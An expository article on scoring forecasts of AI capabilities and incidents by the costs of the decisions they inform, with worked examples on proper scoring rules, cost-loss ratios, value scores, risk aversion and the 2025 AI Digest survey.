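# Scoring forecasts of AI capabilities and incidents by the costs of the decisions they inform

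## How forecasts are scored, and what is forecast about AI

Forecast evaluation is the study of how to judge predictions against what later happened. It began with weather forecasts, and economists and psychologists later took it up. More recently, people have begun to forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) systems will reach a given level of ability and how many harmful incidents AI will cause in a given period. The platforms and institutes that collect these forecasts mostly rank them by general accuracy. But people also use forecasts to make decisions, and ranking forecasts by the losses each would have caused someone who acted on it can give a different order.

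Suppose a developer is about to release ten models in turn and worries that some of them may be able to break into company networks without human help. Extra safeguards cost $1 million per model. A model with this ability does $20 million of damage if released without safeguards, and none with them. Ana puts the chance at 3% for every model, and Ben puts it at 30%. One of the ten turns out to have the ability. On the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy on which lower is better, Ana averages 0.095 and Ben 0.13. A developer who trusted Ana would have expected to lose $600,000 per unprotected model (3% of $20 million), which is less than the price of the safeguards, and so would have gone without them and lost $20 million. A developer who trusted Ben would have protected all ten models for $10 million, half as much, even though Ben's forecasts were less accurate.

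### Forecasts and scoring rules

A point forecast is a single number, such as "120 incidents next year". A probability forecast gives the probability of a yes/no event, such as a 60% chance that a model passes some test by December. A distribution forecast spreads probability over all the values a quantity might take, such as 20% on fewer than 100 incidents, 50% on 100 to 150, and 30% on more than 150.

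A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and the outcome into a number. Scores here are losses, so lower is better, as in the mathematical review *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025). The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 60% forecast scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.51 if the event happens and 0.92 if it doesn't.

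The Brier and logarithmic scores diverge when forecasts are close to 0% or 100%. If an event happens after one forecaster gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%, their Brier scores are 0.980 and 0.998, while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. The choice of rule matters for rare and dangerous events because the Brier score barely separates "very unlikely" from "practically impossible", even when the event happens.

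Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting her true belief. It is easy to invent a rule that lacks this property. The *Scores FAQ* of the forecasting platform Metaculus gives the example of a forecaster who must state the probability of rolling a six with a fair die. Suppose the penalty is one minus the probability she gave to what happened. The honest answer of 17% then receives an average penalty of 0.28, while a false answer of 5% receives only 0.20, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the honest answer has the lower average penalty, 0.139 compared with 0.153.

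A set of forecasts is calibrated if events happen about as often as forecast, so that those given 10% happen about one time in ten. Neither Ana's forecasts nor Ben's were calibrated. A forecaster who gave every model 10% would have been calibrated and would have beaten both of them with a Brier score of 0.09, but would not have known which model was dangerous. A forecaster who gave 90% to that model and 1% to each of the others would have scored 0.001, and the developer would have spent $1 million in total.

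For quantities, evaluators often use the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity is at most x, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 when the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise. The score is in effect the sum of the Brier scores for "at or below x" over every possible cut-off x. If the outcome is 10 incidents, a forecaster who put half her probability on 8 and half on 16 scores 2. A forecaster who put all her probability on 16 scores 6, which is the distance between her forecast and the outcome.

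Forecasts of dates are harder to score because some of the events have not happened by the day of scoring. In *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026) treat the case of a fixed cut-off time, with river floods among their examples. They score only the part of the forecast that lies before the cut-off. This works for whole distributions, medians and other quantiles, but they prove that no scoring method of this kind makes the true mean the best answer. An evaluator can therefore soundly score a median date for an AI capability before the capability arrives, but not a mean date.

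Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the best score in the long run. Ana and Ben are both imperfect, as is every real forecaster of AI, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules will rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. Whoever runs the comparison therefore has to pick a rule that fits its purpose.

### Quality and value

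In *What is a good forecast?*, the meteorologist Allan Murphy (1993) distinguished three meanings of "good". Consistency is the match between a forecast and what the forecaster believes, which proper scoring rules encourage. Quality is the match between forecasts and observations. Value is the benefit, financial or otherwise, that decision makers get from using the forecasts. Murphy added that the relationship between quality and value is nonlinear, and that value may not always rise with quality if quality is measured too narrowly. For example, Ana's forecasts have higher quality on one measure, but Ben's are more valuable to one user.

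The same weather forecasts can be valuable to some users and worthless to others. In *Predictability and economic value*, David Richardson assessed how much yes/no rain forecasts were worth to users who can either pay for protection or risk a loss. The forecasts, made five days ahead by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts for the winter of 2001–02, were of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. Users for whom protection cost about 30% of the loss got up to 40% of the benefit of perfect forecasts. Those for whom it cost less than 20% or more than 60% got nothing. When Richardson replaced the yes/no forecasts with probabilities and let each user choose the probability at which to act, every user gained more.

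A forecast's quality also depends on how it is measured. In another of Richardson's comparisons, the centre's probability forecasts of unusual pressure patterns had no skill after day eight by a measure built on the Brier score. The same forecasts kept substantial skill for all ten days by a measure of how well forecasts separate occasions when an event happens from those when it does not.

The idea of judging forecasts by their costs is older than the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950. Richardson traces the pay-or-risk model to Ångström in 1922. A few years after publishing his score, Brier worked with J. C. Thompson on the rule for when a user should pay for protection, and by 1962 others had applied the model to raisin drying. Economists took up the question separately. In a 1969 essay reprinted in his collected papers, Clive Granger (2001) objected that forecasters normally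 treat the cost of an error as proportional to its square, which he thought unrealistic in economics and management. In those fields, errors in one direction often cost more than errors in the other, and Granger suggested adding a constant to the forecast to make the less costly error more likely. Thirty years later, in *Outline of forecast theory using generalized cost functions*, Granger (1999) concluded that with general cost functions a forecaster usually has to supply the whole probability distribution. A year after that, Granger and Hashem Pesaran argued in *Economic and Statistical Measures of Forecast Accuracy* for tying forecast evaluation more closely to decisions. They noted that meteorologists had continued to do this, while textbooks on economic forecasting hardly mentioned it.

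### Forecasts of capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a defined level of AI ability that, when reached, is meant to trigger safeguards or some other decision. Forecasters use three kinds of measurement to make forecasts about these thresholds.

Benchmarks are the most common subject of AI forecasts. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a score, such as Cybench, which consists of problems from professional hacking competitions. Forecasters usually predict the best score that any AI system will have reached by a certain date. Such a forecast gives the probability of crossing any given threshold only if it includes a distribution. A median alone gives that probability only for the median itself, where it is one half.

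Developers' risk categories are more closely tied to decisions. Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI graded its models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas, including cybersecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The remaining measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. It is the length of task that a system completes successfully 50% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

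Several groups forecast AI capabilities and incidents. The website AI Digest ran a survey on AI progress during 2025 that drew 421 people, most of them through social media and its newsletter. Epoch AI, a research group, describes them as fairly junior and says they expected very fast progress. They predicted scores on five benchmarks and gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its risk levels. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its level for weapons of mass destruction from medium to high, which it did. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has more senior members, including AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers. It also includes superforecasters, people with a record of exceptional accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*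 covers a wave in which panelists forecast results on a hard programming benchmark, as well as hiring and data-centre construction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a later wave on harm events, losses from cybercrime and the date when a major government will restrict the release of a model.

Language models now also make good forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms and questions it generates from public data series. *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The questions also cover far more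 than AI, and skill on them may not carry over fully to forecasting thresholds with little history.

### Forecasts of incident counts

An incident count is the number of harmful or nearly harmful AI events that a stated source records in a period. Forecasters mostly rely on the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The database collects alleged harms and near-harms that implicate an AI system, largely from press reports and public submissions. The OECD monitor automatically gathers incidents and hazards from the news. The OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm, whereas the database's includes near misses (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*).

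Their sizes differ much more. The database held 1,200 incidents in October 2025, and Globaia, citing the Stanford AI Index, gives 362 for 2025. The OECD monitor listed about 19,660 incidents and hazards in early December 2026. A forecast of "AI incidents" therefore means little unless it names the source of the count.

Crowds make some of the forecasts of incident counts. Good Judgment Open's *How many total AI incidents and hazards* (2026), a question that Roche posed, concerned the number of health-care entries in the OECD monitor from February to May 2026. There were 59 entries in the same months of 2024 and 103 in 2025. Participants assigned probabilities to five ranges, and at one point the crowd gave a 72.5% probability to 105 to 134 entries and 2% to 165 or more.

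Statistical models make others. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, fitted three models to deepfake incidents in the AI Incident Database and projected them twelve months ahead:

| Model | Incidents per month | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, which extrapolates from recent values and errors | 8.8 | 5 to 12 |
| Prophet, which extends the trend | 16.4 | 12 to 21 |
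| Gaussian process, which drifts back toward an average | 2.6 | 0 to 6 |

The second and third intervals do not even touch. The average of the three is 9.3, a figure that none of the models gave.

### How these forecasts are scored now, and what they are for

Good Judgment Open scores its forecasters with the Brier score, and Metaculus uses scores based on the logarithmic score. Metaculus reverses the sign, so that higher is better, and rescales the result. Its Baseline score gives an 80% forecast +68 points if the event happens and −132 if it does not. Its Peer score compares each forecaster with the others on the same question. Metaculus averages both scores over the time a question is open. Tournament organisers can weight questions differently, but they typically do so because some questions overlap heavily, not because the stakes differ.

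Other forecasts are checked less strictly. Epoch AI's review of the AI Digest survey mainly compares median forecasts with outcomes. Abraham and colleagues chose among eight versions of their ARIMA model using the Akaike information criterion, which measures how well a model fits existing data, with a penalty for complexity. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but it doesn't show how well the model predicts months outside that data. None of these methods includes a number representing a cost.

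Most forecasters state only broad purposes. The Forecasting Research Institute says LEAP aims for "precise, policy-relevant predictions". Abraham and colleagues are more specific. They divide the life of an AI harm into six phases, from no recorded cases through rapid expansion to rare and under control, and pair the phases with measures that range from early-warning monitoring to mandatory reporting and audits. They suggest that a high probability of rapid expansion could trigger human review, but they don't specify how high. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use a similar scheme for trends between two past periods. They call for urgent investigation and perhaps regulation if both the number of people exposed and the harm per exposure are growing, and suggest that further action may be unnecessary if both are falling.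 Forecasts of these trends could inform the same decisions earlier.

The deepfake projections are for "operational planning", and Abraham and colleagues advise planning for several scenarios, with 9.3 incidents a month as a central estimate. For an agency hiring staff to handle such cases, whether 9.3 is a good number to plan on depends on how much worse an unhandled case is than an idle employee.

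## Turning a decision into a score

A problem like the agency's staffing one arises with any forecast that someone plans to act on. The evaluator has to write down the decision, assign a cost to each possible outcome, and calculate the score from those costs.

### The procedure

Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*, set out a general method for doing this. Broken into small steps, it runs as follows:

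1. List the actions the user can take.
2. List the outcomes that matter to the choice.
3. Fill in the loss for every pair of action and outcome. The completed table is the loss function.
4. For each forecast, find the action with the lowest expected loss for a user who believes the forecast. This is the Bayes act.
5. After the outcome, look up the loss that this action produced. That loss is the forecast's score.

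Suppose a developer is choosing safeguards for a new model that criminals might use to attack company networks. It can release the model with no safeguards, partial safeguards or full ones. Partial safeguards cost $10 million and let through $30 million of the harm an attack would do. Full safeguards cost $30 million and stop all of it. In $ million, the losses are:

| Action | No attack | Attack |
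|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 0 | 100 |
| Partial safeguards | 10 | 40 |
| Full safeguards | 30 | 30 |

If the probability of an attack is p, the expected losses are 100p with no safeguards, 10 + 30p with partial ones and 30 with full ones. The first two are equal at p = 1/7, or about 14%, and the last two are equal at p = 2/3. The developer should therefore go without safeguards when p is below 1/7, buy partial ones when it is between 1/7 and 2/3, and buy full ones when it is above 2/3.

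Given a forecast of 10%, the developer chooses no safeguards, because the expected loss is 10, compared with 13 for partial safeguards and 30 for full ones. Given a forecast of 30%, the developer chooses partial safeguards, because the expected loss is 19, compared with 30 for either alternative. The table below gives the loss in each case and the regret, which is the loss beyond what the developer would have incurred with perfect foresight. With perfect foresight, the developer would have spent nothing if no attack was coming and 30 if one was.

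| Forecast | Action | Loss, no attack | Loss, attack | Regret, no attack | Regret, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No safeguards | 0 | 100 | 0 | 70 |
| 30% | Partial safeguards | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 |

Regret, which *On the Role of Decision Theory in Uncertainty Analysis* (2010) also calls opportunity loss, is the loss minus the part that nobody could have avoided. That part depends only on the outcome, so regret ranks forecasts in the same order as the loss itself. In an example from Gerding and colleagues, a health agency has 10 units of a medical supply for two regions and, based on its forecast, sends 2 to the first and 8 to the second. The regions turn out to need 1 and 10. Two units of need go unmet, but one would have gone unmet however the agency had divided the supply, so the forecast scores 1.

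The outcomes in step 2 have to be ones that the action does not affect. If the second column of the developer's table had been "damage occurs", full safeguards would have made that outcome less likely, and a forecast of damage that prompted the developer to adopt them would have looked wrong if they prevented the damage. Using an attempted attack as the outcome avoids this problem, as long as safeguards don't also deter attackers. For the same reason, Gerding and colleagues apply their score to hospital beds and ventilators, which meet a need that arises whether or not they are supplied, and exclude vaccines, which reduce that need.

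The Bayes act is also hypothetical. A real developer might weigh the forecast against its own tests, or ignore it. The score measures what would have happened to someone who relied on the forecast alone. The procedure stops at step 3 if nobody can put numbers in the table. Gerding and colleagues think providing those numbers may be essentially impossible for some users, such as officials who use forecasts to inform the public about an outbreak.

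### Why the score is proper

A score built this way is always proper, and the proof takes one line. Write s(x, y) for the loss from action x when the outcome is y, and x_F for the Bayes act under forecast F. The score is then S(F, y) = s(x_F, y). Suppose a forecaster believes F and wonders whether to report some other forecast G. Taking expectations under her real belief F,

E_F[S(F, Y)] = E_F[s(x_F, Y)] ≤ E_F[s(x_G, Y)] = E_F[S(G, Y)]

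The inequality holds because x_F is, by definition, the action with the lowest expected loss under F. Reporting G instead may change the user's action, but it cannot lower the loss that the forecaster expects. The argument holds for any number of actions and outcomes, and for regret as well as loss.

The score is usually not strictly proper, because different forecasts can lead to the same action. In the developer's case, every forecast between 1/7 and 2/3 leads to partial safeguards, so a forecaster who believes the probability is 20% but reports 60% gets the same score as for reporting 20%. In the medical supply example, a second forecast that doubles the expected need in both regions produces the same division of supplies and the same score. *Decision-Focused Learning* (2026) makes the general point that, in a common class of planning problems, multiplying every predicted cost by the same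 positive number leaves the decision loss unchanged. An imperfect prediction can therefore have zero decision loss, as a perfect one always does.

The difference between a 20% and a 60% forecast has no value to this developer, but it might matter a great deal to another user of the same forecasts with different costs. A forecast exactly at a switching point, such as 1/7, makes two actions equally good in expectation, but one will turn out better than the other. The evaluator should therefore set a rule for ties before the outcome is known.

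### What a forecast is worth in money

Average losses are enough to rank forecasts, but someone deciding whether to pay for a forecast also wants to know how much money it would save her compared with what she already has. This saving, the forecast's money-metric value, is her average expense when she acts on a baseline forecast minus her average expense when she acts on the new one. Granger and Pesaran (1996), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Forecast Evaluation*, similarly proposed evaluating forecasts by their average realised value to the decision maker.

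Suppose the developer releases ten models, the past rate of attacks is 20%, and criminals attack two of the ten. A baseline forecast of 20% for every model leads the developer to apply partial safeguards each time. A forecaster called Carla distinguishes between the models better, giving 70% to three of them, including the two that criminals attack, and 5% to the other seven.

| Forecast | Actions | Average loss ($ million) | Value over baseline | Value score |
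|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for each (baseline) | Partial for all | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% for each | None for all | 20 | −4 | −0.4 |
| 30% for each | Partial for all | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | Full for 3, none for 7 | 9 | 7 | 0.7 |
| Perfect foresight | Full for 2, none for 8 | 6 | 10 | 1 |

The forecasts of 10% and 30% have the same Brier score, 0.17, because each is ten points away from the actual attack rate of 20%. Acting on the 10% forecast costs the developer $4 million more per model than acting on the 30% forecast.

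The last column expresses the value as a share of what perfect foresight would have gained:

VS = (E_baseline − E_forecast) / (E_baseline − E_perfect)

Each E is an average expense. Higher value scores are better, unlike losses. A score of 1 means the forecast was as useful as perfect foresight, 0 means it was no more useful than the baseline, and a negative score means the user would have done better using the baseline.

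Gerlee, Lundh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts in a cost-loss situation*, applied this formula to American influenza forecasts. They supposed that a health authority must choose whether to prepare for a severe season. One model issued forecasts in seven seasons, of which one was severe. It gave that season a 54.5% chance of being severe and no other season more than 38.5%. If preparing costs half as much as being caught unprepared, the authority should prepare whenever the forecast is above 50%. It would then have prepared only in the severe season, and the model's value score is 1. If preparing costs 60% as much, the threshold rises to 60% and the authority would never have prepared. It would have made the same choice using the baseline probability of 32%, so the score falls to 0.

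For a fixed set of decisions, the value score ranks forecasts in the same order as their average losses, since the baseline and perfect-foresight terms are the same for all of them. But when value scores are averaged across decisions, a score of 0.7 counts the same whether perfect foresight would have saved $10 million or $10,000. An evaluator who cares about the total should therefore add up the actual and possible savings across decisions before dividing. The score is also undefined when the baseline already matches perfect foresight, because the denominator is then zero. This will happen often with rare harms. If there are no attacks in a year and the baseline recommended no safeguards, no forecast could have improved on it.

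Gerlee and colleagues also compare two forecasting models directly by using one as the baseline. The score depends on which one is chosen. Carla's value score relative to the forecaster who always said 10% is 0.79, while that forecaster's score relative to Carla is −3.7. The difference in money is $11 million per model either way, so it is easier to report.

### Users who dislike risk

So far the developer has cared only about its average expense. But a small company that could not survive a $100 million loss would pay more than the expected loss to eliminate the risk. The usual way to account for this is to use the certainty equivalent, the sure loss that a user would find exactly as bad as the risky one.

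To calculate it, an evaluator needs a utility function, which translates money into how much the user cares about it. Laugesen, Thyer and colleagues (2023), in *Flexible forecast value metric suitable for a wide range of decisions*, use one in which aversion to risk stays the same however rich the user is. For an uncertain loss X, it gives

certainty equivalent = (1/A) × ln E[exp(A·X)]

where A measures how strongly the user dislikes risk. As A approaches zero, the certainty equivalent approaches the expected loss.

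A developer with A = 0.02 per $ million finds an even chance of losing $100 million or nothing as bad as a sure loss of about $72 million. Under a forecast of 10%, its certainty equivalents are $24.7 million for no safeguards, $14.0 million for partial ones and $30 million for full ones. It therefore buys partial safeguards, while a developer who looked only at averages would buy none. The switching points fall from 14% and 67% to about 4% and 60%, so forecasts of 10% and 30% now lead to the same action and receive the same score.

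To measure value for such users, Laugesen and colleagues replace the expenses in the value score with utilities:

RUV = (U_baseline − U_forecast) / (U_baseline − U_perfect)

RUV stands for relative utility value, and each U is the average utility of the outcomes the user got after choosing the action with the highest expected utility. For a risk-neutral user, utility is expense with the sign reversed, and the formula reduces to the value score.

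For the risk-averse developer, Carla's forecasts have a relative utility value of only 0.08, although their value score was 0.7. In certainty equivalents, they are worth about $0.7 million per model instead of $7 million. This is because Carla gave each of the seven safe models a probability of 5%, just above the point at which this developer starts buying partial safeguards. The developer therefore pays $10 million per model to protect seven models that nobody attacks. If Carla had said 2%, the relative utility value would have been 0.68.

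Laugesen and colleagues found that risk aversion more often raises the value of forecasts. They tested forecasts of the flow of the Murray River in Australia, made up to 30 days ahead, for users with four levels of risk aversion. The level made almost no difference when the decision depended on ordinary or moderately high flows. It began to matter when the decision depended on roughly the highest 2% of flows, where the damage is greatest, and there the most risk-averse users gained the most. In Carla's case, risk aversion lowers the value of the forecasts because her probabilities for the safe models were slightly too high for a cautious user to act on. An evaluator therefore has to work out the direction of the effect for each decision.

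### Why squared error rarely comes from a real decision

Evaluators who use squared error seldom derive it from a decision. Lee (2007), in *Loss Functions in Time Series Forecasting*, follows Granger in attributing squared error's popularity largely to mathematical convenience. Granger and Machina (2006), in *Forecasting and Decision Theory*, examine which loss functions can arise when a user with given preferences and options acts on a forecast, and what a given loss function implies about the user.

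Consider a point forecast f that the user treats as certain. Let a(f) be the best action if f comes true. When the outcome is y, the loss due to the forecast is the regret:

L(f, y) = s(a(f), y) − s(a(y), y)

This loss is never negative, and it is zero when the forecast is right. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz (2019), in *Unrestricted and controlled identification of loss functions*, also assume that every wrong forecast has a positive loss, and cite Granger and Machina's approach as one justification. This assumption requires a different best action for every outcome. It fails when the user has only a few possible actions, because many wrong forecasts then still lead to the best action.

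Squared error requires much more. If L(f, y) = k(f − y)², the equation above can be rearranged to show what the user's losses must look like:

s(a, y) = h(y) + k(g(a) − y)²

Here h(y) is a cost that no action can affect, and g(a) is the outcome for which action a is ideal. For an agency hiring staff to handle incidents, g(a) would be the number of cases that a given staff can handle with no spare capacity. Under squared error, having staff for 20 cases too many is exactly as bad as having staff for 20 too few. Spare capacity for 40 cases costs four times as much as spare capacity for 20, although wages would only double, and a shortfall of 20 does the same harm when 30 cases arrive as when 3,000 do. Granger and Machina call the properties that squared error implies highly restrictive and not particularly realistic.

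The Brier score, a squared error, has a similar restriction. It fits a user who can set safeguards at any level a from 0 to 1 and whose losses, apart from costs no action can affect, are proportional to a² if there is no attack and (1 − a)² if there is one. For this user, the cost of full safeguards when there is no attack must equal their net saving when there is one, but in the developer's table the cost is 30 and the net saving is 70.

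Granger and Machina reject the argument that squared error might serve as an approximation when forecasts are nearly right. Any smooth loss function with a minimum of zero looks like a parabola near that minimum, but the parabola can be steep at one outcome and shallow at another, whereas squared error uses the same k at every outcome. They propose "location-dependent" loss functions, in which the loss from an error can depend on where it occurs as well as on its size. Forecasts of AI capabilities are also rarely close enough to the outcome for such an approximation to help.

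### Errors to check for

The most common mistake in building the table is probably leaving out an action. If the table omitted partial safeguards, the developer would switch from none to full at 30%. A forecast of 20% would then lead to no safeguards and score 100 if an attack happened, instead of its real score of 40. Laugesen and colleagues found a similar distortion in their river forecasts for the second week ahead. For users whose protection cost more than 60% of the loss it prevented, the forecasts were worse than the baseline if the evaluator modelled the decision as a choice between acting and not acting, but better than the baseline if the user could match spending to five levels of flow or to the exact flow.

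The table should exclude sunk costs, which are money the user has already spent and cannot recover. Suppose the developer has already paid $6 million of the $10 million for partial safeguards. Finishing them costs another $4 million, so the losses in that row should be 4 and 34, and the first switching point falls from 14% to about 6%. A forecast of 10% now leads to partial safeguards. An evaluator who includes the $6 million would assign that forecast a loss of 100 after an attack instead of 34.

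A cost that is the same for every action does not cause this problem. Lee shows that a choice between two actions depends only on the difference between their payoffs in each outcome, so any cost common to both cancels out. For risk-averse users, however, a common cost that arises only in the bad outcome can still affect the choice. If every attack also brought $20 million in legal fees whatever the safeguards, a risk-averse developer would have more reason to protect itself.

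An evaluator can also make a forecast look better than it was by choosing the switching points after seeing the outcomes. If the developer had bought partial safeguards at anything above 9%, the forecaster who always said 10% would have cost it 16 per model instead of 20, but nothing in the table justified choosing 9% beforehand. Laugesen and colleagues describe a widespread version of this practice, in which evaluators try many probability thresholds and report the best result for each user. They say people frequently ignore the problem even though it is well understood.

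A weak baseline has a similar effect on the value score. If the baseline were to buy full safeguards for every model, at an average expense of 30, the forecaster who always said 10% would have a value score of 0.42. With the past rate of attacks as the baseline, the same forecasts score −0.4. The forecasts rank in the same order either way, but these look worth buying only against the weak baseline. Laugesen and colleagues recommend using whatever information the decision makers rely on now as the baseline. Such a baseline can be hard to beat. When Gerding and colleagues compared COVID-19 forecasts with two simple rules for sharing out supplies, one of them by population, only a forecast that combined several models did better than both.

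## Scoring the probability that a capability threshold will be crossed

Someone who follows a forecast about a capability threshold often chooses only between taking a precaution now and going without it. The procedure for building a score then needs only one number from the user, the ratio of the precaution's cost to what it saves.

### When to act, and what a mistake costs

Suppose the precaution costs C whether or not any AI system crosses the threshold. Without it, a crossing causes a loss L that the precaution would have prevented. If the forecast probability is p, going without costs pL on average, so the user should act when pL is greater than C. Dividing by L gives

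p > θ, where θ = C/L

Here θ is the cost-loss ratio. The developer who followed Ana or Ben could pay $1 million for safeguards that prevented $20 million of damage, so its θ was 0.05, and it needed a forecast only to learn whether the probability was above 5%.

A user who acts when no crossing follows has had a false alarm and has wasted C. A user who does nothing before a crossing has had a miss. She loses L when she could have spent C, so her regret is L − C. In the other two cases she did what perfect foresight would have advised. Dividing these regrets by L gives the elementary score:

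| | No crossing (y = 0) | Crossing (y = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| p > θ, so the user acts | θ | 0 |
| p ≤ θ, so the user does not act | 0 | 1 − θ |

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues, 2015) uses this form. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) doubles every value, which doesn't change the rankings. At θ = 0.05, Ana's forecasts of 3% lead to one miss, which scores 0.95, and Ben's forecasts of 30% lead to nine false alarms, which score 0.45 in total. Multiplying these scores by the $20 million loss gives regrets of $19 million for Ana and $9 million for Ben.

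An evaluator can find θ without knowing C and L separately. If the user would regret a miss nine times as much as a false alarm, then (1 − θ)/θ = 9, so θ = 0.1.

A crossing usually does no damage by itself, so L is an expected loss. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* collected estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity. The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, or 1.5% if language models gained several abilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. By those estimates, if a precaution removed all the added risk for a year, L would be 1.2% of the damage from such an epidemic.

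A choice among more than two actions breaks down into two-action choices. For the developer choosing between no, partial and full safeguards, moving from none to partial costs $10 million if no attack comes and saves $60 million if one does, so L = 70 and θ = 1/7. Moving from partial to full costs another $20 million if no attack comes and saves another $10 million if one does, so L = 30 and θ = 2/3. The developer's regret under any forecast, in millions of dollars, is 70 times the elementary score at 1/7 plus 30 times the elementary score at 2/3. For example, if the developer uses no safeguards and an attack comes, the regret is 60 + 10 = 70, as in the earlier table.

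### The users implied by the Brier and logarithmic scores

General accuracy scores are also sums of elementary scores, only with many more terms. Take a large group of users whose cost-loss ratios lie evenly between 0 and 1 and give them all the same forecast p. If no crossing follows, the users with θ below p have had a false alarm, and each scores θ. If a crossing follows, the users with θ at or above p have had a miss, and each scores 1 − θ. Twice the total is

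2 ∫₀ᵖ θ dθ = p² if no crossing follows

2 ∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ) dθ = (1 − p)² if one does

These are the two values of the Brier score, so ranking forecasters by it is the same as ranking them by the average regret of users whose θ values are spread evenly over the possible range.

The logarithmic score gives each user a weight of 1/(θ(1 − θ)) instead of 2:

∫₀ᵖ θ/(θ(1 − θ)) dθ = −ln(1 − p) if no crossing follows

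∫ₚ¹ (1 − θ)/(θ(1 − θ)) dθ = −ln p if one does

The logarithmic score gives a weight of 4 to a user with θ = 0.5, 11 to one with θ = 0.1, and 101 to one with θ = 0.01, which is why it differs so much from the Brier score on small probabilities. In the earlier example of an event that happens after forecasts of 1% and 0.1%, only users with θ between 0.001 and 0.01 would have acted differently on the two forecasts. They make up 0.9% of the users behind the Brier score, and the two Brier scores differ by just 0.018. The logarithmic scores differ by 2.3 because they give these users much more weight.

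People disagree about how heavily a score should penalize a forecast of zero for an event that then happens. Dimitriadis and colleagues quote the economist Reinhard Selten, who thought it unacceptable to treat a forecast of zero for something extremely improbable as "an unforgivable sin". In their comparison of solar flare forecasts, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin (0.184 against 0.193). But the agency's logarithmic score was infinite, because at least once it gave zero probability to an outcome that then occurred.

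For capability thresholds, much depends on what the users have in common. Elementary scores are in units of L, so the Brier score implicitly gives all its users the same L. A user with θ = 0.01 then has a precaution fifty times cheaper than a user with θ = 0.5, and little money is at stake in her false alarms. Suppose instead that all users can buy the same $1 million precaution and differ in how much damage it would prevent. Spreading them evenly over θ and adding up their regrets in $ million gives a different proper score:

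p if no crossing follows, and −ln p − (1 − p) if one does

If the event happens, this penalty is 3.6 for a forecast of 1% and 5.9 for a forecast of 0.1%, much closer to the logarithmic score than to the Brier score. An evaluator who expects forecast users to have similar safeguard costs but very different potential damage therefore has a reason to prefer a score that severely penalizes near-zero forecasts when the event happens.

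### The AI Digest survey of 2025

The AI Digest survey included four questions about capability thresholds, each asking whether OpenAI would report a system with a higher risk level by the end of 2025. The levels were "pre-mitigation", meaning before any safeguards. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, give the wording and the dates: the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Epoch AI reports the medians and the outcomes, from which the Brier scores follow:

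| Risk category | Level in question | Median forecast | Outcome | Brier score of the median | Brier score of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | High | 30% | Yes | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| Model autonomy | Medium | 65% | Yes | 0.1225 | 0.25 |
| Persuasion | High | 40% | None | – | – |
| Average | | | | 0.2575 | 0.25 |

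The median forecast of several hundred people had a slightly worse Brier score than always forecasting 50% would have. Its logarithmic score was also worse, at 0.715 against 0.693.

Elementary scores show which users would have noticed. All three events happened, so the only possible mistake was a miss.

| θ | Acting on the median | Acting on 50% | Average score, median | Average score, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
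| Below 0.3 | Prepares for all three | Prepares for all three | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | Misses the weapons category | Prepares for all three | (1 − θ)/3 | 0 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | Misses the weapons category | Misses all three | (1 − θ)/3 | 1 − θ |
| 0.6 to 0.65 | Prepares only for autonomy | Misses all three | 2(1 − θ)/3 | 1 − θ |
| 0.65 and above | Misses all three | Misses all three | 1 − θ | 1 − θ |

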